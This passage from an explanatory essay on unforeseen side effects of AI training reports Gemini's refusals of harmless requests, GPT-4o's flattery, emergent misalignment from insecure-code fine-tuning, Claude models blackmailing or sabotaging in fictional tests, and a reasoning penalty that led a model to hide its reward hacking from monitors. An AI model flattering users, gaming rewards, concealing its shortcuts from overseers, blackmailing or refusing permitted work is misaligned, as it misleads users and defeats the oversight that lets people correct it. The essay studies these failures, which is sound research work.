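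The testers' unease looks in hindsight like a missed warning, but OpenAI did not say how often testers also felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, too few to establish how reliable such impressions are. It nevertheless promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let some users try models earlier. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem with this update, but not a different fault that OpenAI had not thought to measure.

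By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, which it said removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The sycophancy came from training, yet an instruction quickly suppressed much of it. This is another reason to treat Google's quick fixes to Gemini's written answers as weak evidence of what caused their problems.

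### Training on insecure code

Flattery was at least a plausible result of OpenAI's change, which rewarded approval. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found a side effect much less obviously connected to its cause. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

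The code alone did not cause the hostility. In a comparison set, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and the model trained on those examples did not become hostile on other subjects. The model apparently learned from what the examples implied about the assistant, which in the original set was quietly harming the person it was supposed to help. Someone who checked only the code would have found the two sets nearly identical and had no reason to predict different results.

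Ordinary safety tests could also have missed the change. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of this research that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. A test made up of such requests might show little wrong with a model that gives malicious answers to open questions about power or society.

The same review covers later experiments that reproduced the effect without code. Researchers trained models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, and the models became misaligned on other subjects. They could even produce the effect with the smallest possible version of LoRA, which trains only a small addition to a model's weights. In this version, the addition to a table of weights $W$ consists of one column of numbers,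 $b$, multiplied by one row, $a^{\top}$. For an input $x$, the layer then computes

$$W'x = Wx + b\,(a \cdot x)$$

The second term always points in the direction $b$, and the input affects only its size and sign. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, the addition contains 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many as the original. So small a change seems unlikely to teach a model separate bad habits for medicine, politics and personal advice. More likely, the original model already had a general tendency toward bad behavior, learned from the villains and bad advice in its training text, and fine-tuning strengthened it.

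Two other results support this explanation. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* found that steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, can cause the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts had moderate to high overlap. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong candidate for one that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

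A developer can try to contain such a change by penalising it elsewhere. The review cites work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that used a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A typical penalty of this type changes the training objective to

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

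Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the narrow task, $E$ is a set of prompts outside it, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies whenever the new model's answers to the prompts in $E$ move away from the old model's.

Unlike Google's review, this method doesn't depend on anyone recognising an error. If historical subjects made up between 0.5% and 2% of ordinary requests, the range used earlier for illustration, a random set of 10,000 prompts would include between 50 and 200 of them, even if nobody had thought to test for them. A developer could also use the divergence only to measure change, and read the prompts on which the model had changed most. But Google wanted to change how Gemini drew dog walkers, and the penalty would have resisted that change as well as the change to popes. A reviewer would still have had to sort the wanted changes from the unwanted ones.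 The method would have suited the refusals better, since Google had no reason to want Gemini to respond differently to someone selling a goldfish.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether a model is cheating. One common form, called reward hacking, is taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

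The detailed figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and "not part of any production model", so the fault was not in Argon itself. Over the course of training:

- The frequency of terms related to hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%.
- Features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
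- The share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning, rather than training by itself, caused the decrease.

How badly a developer might have been misled depends on which figure it was watching. Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and the number of hacks grew by 26%, as the associated features did. It would then have hacked 126 tasks at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% drop, an apparent improvement, while silent hacks quadrupled. The words fell much faster than the number of hacks mentioned, perhaps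 because the model was still describing its shortcuts but more briefly or in milder terms.

Nobody had planned this penalty, so there was no official prediction to compare with the result. The general danger, however, was familiar. Dragan and Popa gave the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer could not easily have predicted how much damage a given amount of training would do.

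A similar accident at OpenAI turned out differently. The company discovered that some of its graders, the language models that score answers during training, had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence that this had done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Results on a test of how well outsiders could monitor the models stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and again found no effect.

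Google's accident put stronger pressure on the reasoning than OpenAI's did. Google's penalty acted directly on the reasoning, while OpenAI's graders only had access to it, and for GPT-5.4 Thinking the affected grader scored only 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the accident had raised. But it pointed out that weak pressure can still matter in a very large training run. If the run involved ten trillion tokens (fragments of text), the affected grader scored 1.5% of them, and access to the reasoning changed its score 1% of the time, the pressure would have acted on 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's comparison of graders was not sensitive enough to rule out a 1% effect.

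The monitoring test might also have missed the most worrying possibility. If a model had occasionally written that it wanted power, and had lost reward only then, it could have learned to leave out such remarks while its reasoning stayed informative about everything else. Redwood Research thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed evidence of this kind. Anthropic had made the same type of mistake, exposing the reasoning of three models in 8% of their training episodes. Such accidents make prediction harder because a developer can't forecast the effect of a change it doesn't know it has made. OpenAI found its own accidents only after building a system to search its past training runs for them.

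### Forecasting a change from the training data

Researchers have started to look for side effects before training begins. Chen and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), used the model's internal activity. They first chose a trait, such as sycophancy, and had the model answer questions under instructions that brought the trait out and under instructions that suppressed it. Subtracting the average activity in the second set of answers from that in the first gave a direction, $v$, that represents the trait. They then measured how far a set of training examples lay in that direction, compared with what the model would have written by itself:

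$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big]\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the answer in the training data, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's own answer, and $h$ is the average activity for that answer. A large positive $\Delta$ predicts that training on the data will strengthen the trait. The prediction worked for the traits studied, which also included malice and a tendency to make things up. The method could flag individual examples as well as whole datasets.

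With an adjustment, this method could have given OpenAI an early warning about sycophancy. The kind of training that OpenAI changed has no fixed set of answers to examine, because the model writes new ones as it learns. OpenAI would have had to collect the answers that scored highly under its new mix of rewards and measure those. The method also requires someone to name the trait in advance.

The method would not have helped predict Gemini's pictures if an instruction caused them, because there would have been no training data to examine. If Solana's sources are right that Google trained a small model on example rewrites, Google could have defined a trait such as "adds an ethnicity whatever the setting" and measured the examples for it. But anyone who had thought of that trait could simply have looked for historical requests among the examples. The method is more useful for the refusals,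 because excessive caution is an obvious trait to track and is hard to judge by reading thousands of answers that each seem reasonable.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. Emergent misalignment affects some questions more than others, so testers could use these forecasts to decide where to look. Applied to Gemini, the method might have identified the subjects that a correction would damage. However, researchers have to train such a predictor on questions whose scores after tuning they already know. Google would have needed an earlier tuning run with the same fault, and scoring that counted the inaccurate images of popes as errors.

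Developers also can't predict the effects of tuning from the training data alone, because those effects depend on what the model has learned before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models that received the same alignment training adopted different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier. A developer therefore can't assume that last year's tuning data will have the same effects on this year's model.

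Developers can be wrong even about which stage of training produced a known behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They then trained these versions only on Gemini's example answers. The resulting models were "remarkably similar" to the finished products on a range of safety tests, including how often they refused harmless prompts that looked harmful. The researchers had expected the later stages, which use rewards, to matter more.

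If this had also been true in 2024, Gemini's refusals would have been more likely to come from its example answers than from the "over-aggressive RLHF" that Stratechery suspected. This is a stretch, because Gemini has changed a great deal, and the researchers warned that the result might not hold for future versions or for other companies' models. If the example answers determine most of a model's caution, a developer can train a version on them alone and count its refusals before doing the rest of the training.

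### Training that carries over to new situations

A developer would have less to predict if it could train a model to behave sensibly in situations new to both of them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways of doing this with Anthropic's models. Despite their existing training, Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests that gave them a goal and an unethical way of reaching it. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this happened mainly because almost all of the safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted by itself with software tools and fell back on habits from its original training text.

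Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 by fine-tuning it on about 10,000 scenarios similar to those in three tests, with the assistant behaving well in each. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15% of trials, averaged over the tests. It fell to about 3% when the assistant also explained its values and reasoning in the training answers. But training on scenarios close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Anthropic had included such scenarios in the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

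Training worked better with a quite different set of examples, in which the user, not the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of these examples improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in the broader audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the model misbehaved in 19% of trials, about 19 times as often as with the step included.

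The warning about training on the test is the most useful part of this for Google. After the complaints, Google could have trained Gemini on correct pictures of popes, Vikings and senators, and then found that it drew them correctly. If the training had not carried over to other subjects, Gemini might still have got ice hockey teams or Ming dynasty officials wrong, and Google could no longer have used its best prompts as a test. A developer can guard against this by reserving some subjects for testing only.

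Google might also have improved Gemini's images by training it on explanations of why variety suits a request for a dog walker but not one for a medieval pope. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the language model whose plans added women to all-male events already had the facts, but needed to get better at judging when the instruction applied. Kutasov and colleagues showed that explanations can teach this kind of judgment in ethical dilemmas, but nobody appears to have tested the method on images of people. Kutasov and colleagues also found out which data worked by trying many versions, and described several of the results as surprising, so they had not really predicted even their successes.

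In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less encouraging about the method in general. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This seems to conflict with the experiments on insecure code, where narrow training spread much too widely, but the findings can both be true because how far a lesson spreads depends on what the model already does and on what the examples imply. Developers may therefore find that a harmful lesson affects subjects nobody connected with it, even though a good one may not extend beyond the situations in the training data.

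Lindsey's team now prioritises work that could help within about six to eighteen months, partly to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. Its tools translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Such a tool could have helped Google find out why Gemini refused a request about meat or a white couple. It would have helped less with the pictures, because the rewritten prompts were already in plain text and Google could have read them.

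### The cases side by side

Gemini is the only one of these cases in which outsiders still don't know what the developer's own tests measured.

| Case | What changed | Expected effect | What the checks showed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pictures of people, 2024 | Probably a hidden instruction to vary people; the cause of the refusals is unknown | More varied people where a request left them open | Google published no results; testers reportedly worried about racist stereotypes | Wrong people in historical pictures, and refusals of harmless requests |
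| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Several changes to training, including a reward for user approval | A more intuitive and effective personality | Good test scores and satisfied users, but some uneasy testers | Flattery; OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days |
| Insecure code experiment, 2025 | Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code | Insecure code | Later work found that such models can still refuse direct harmful requests | Misaligned answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code |
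| Google's reasoning penalty, reported in 2026 | A penalty for shortcuts, accidentally applied to written reasoning | Fewer shortcuts | 61% fewer terms related to hacking | Silent hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all hacks |
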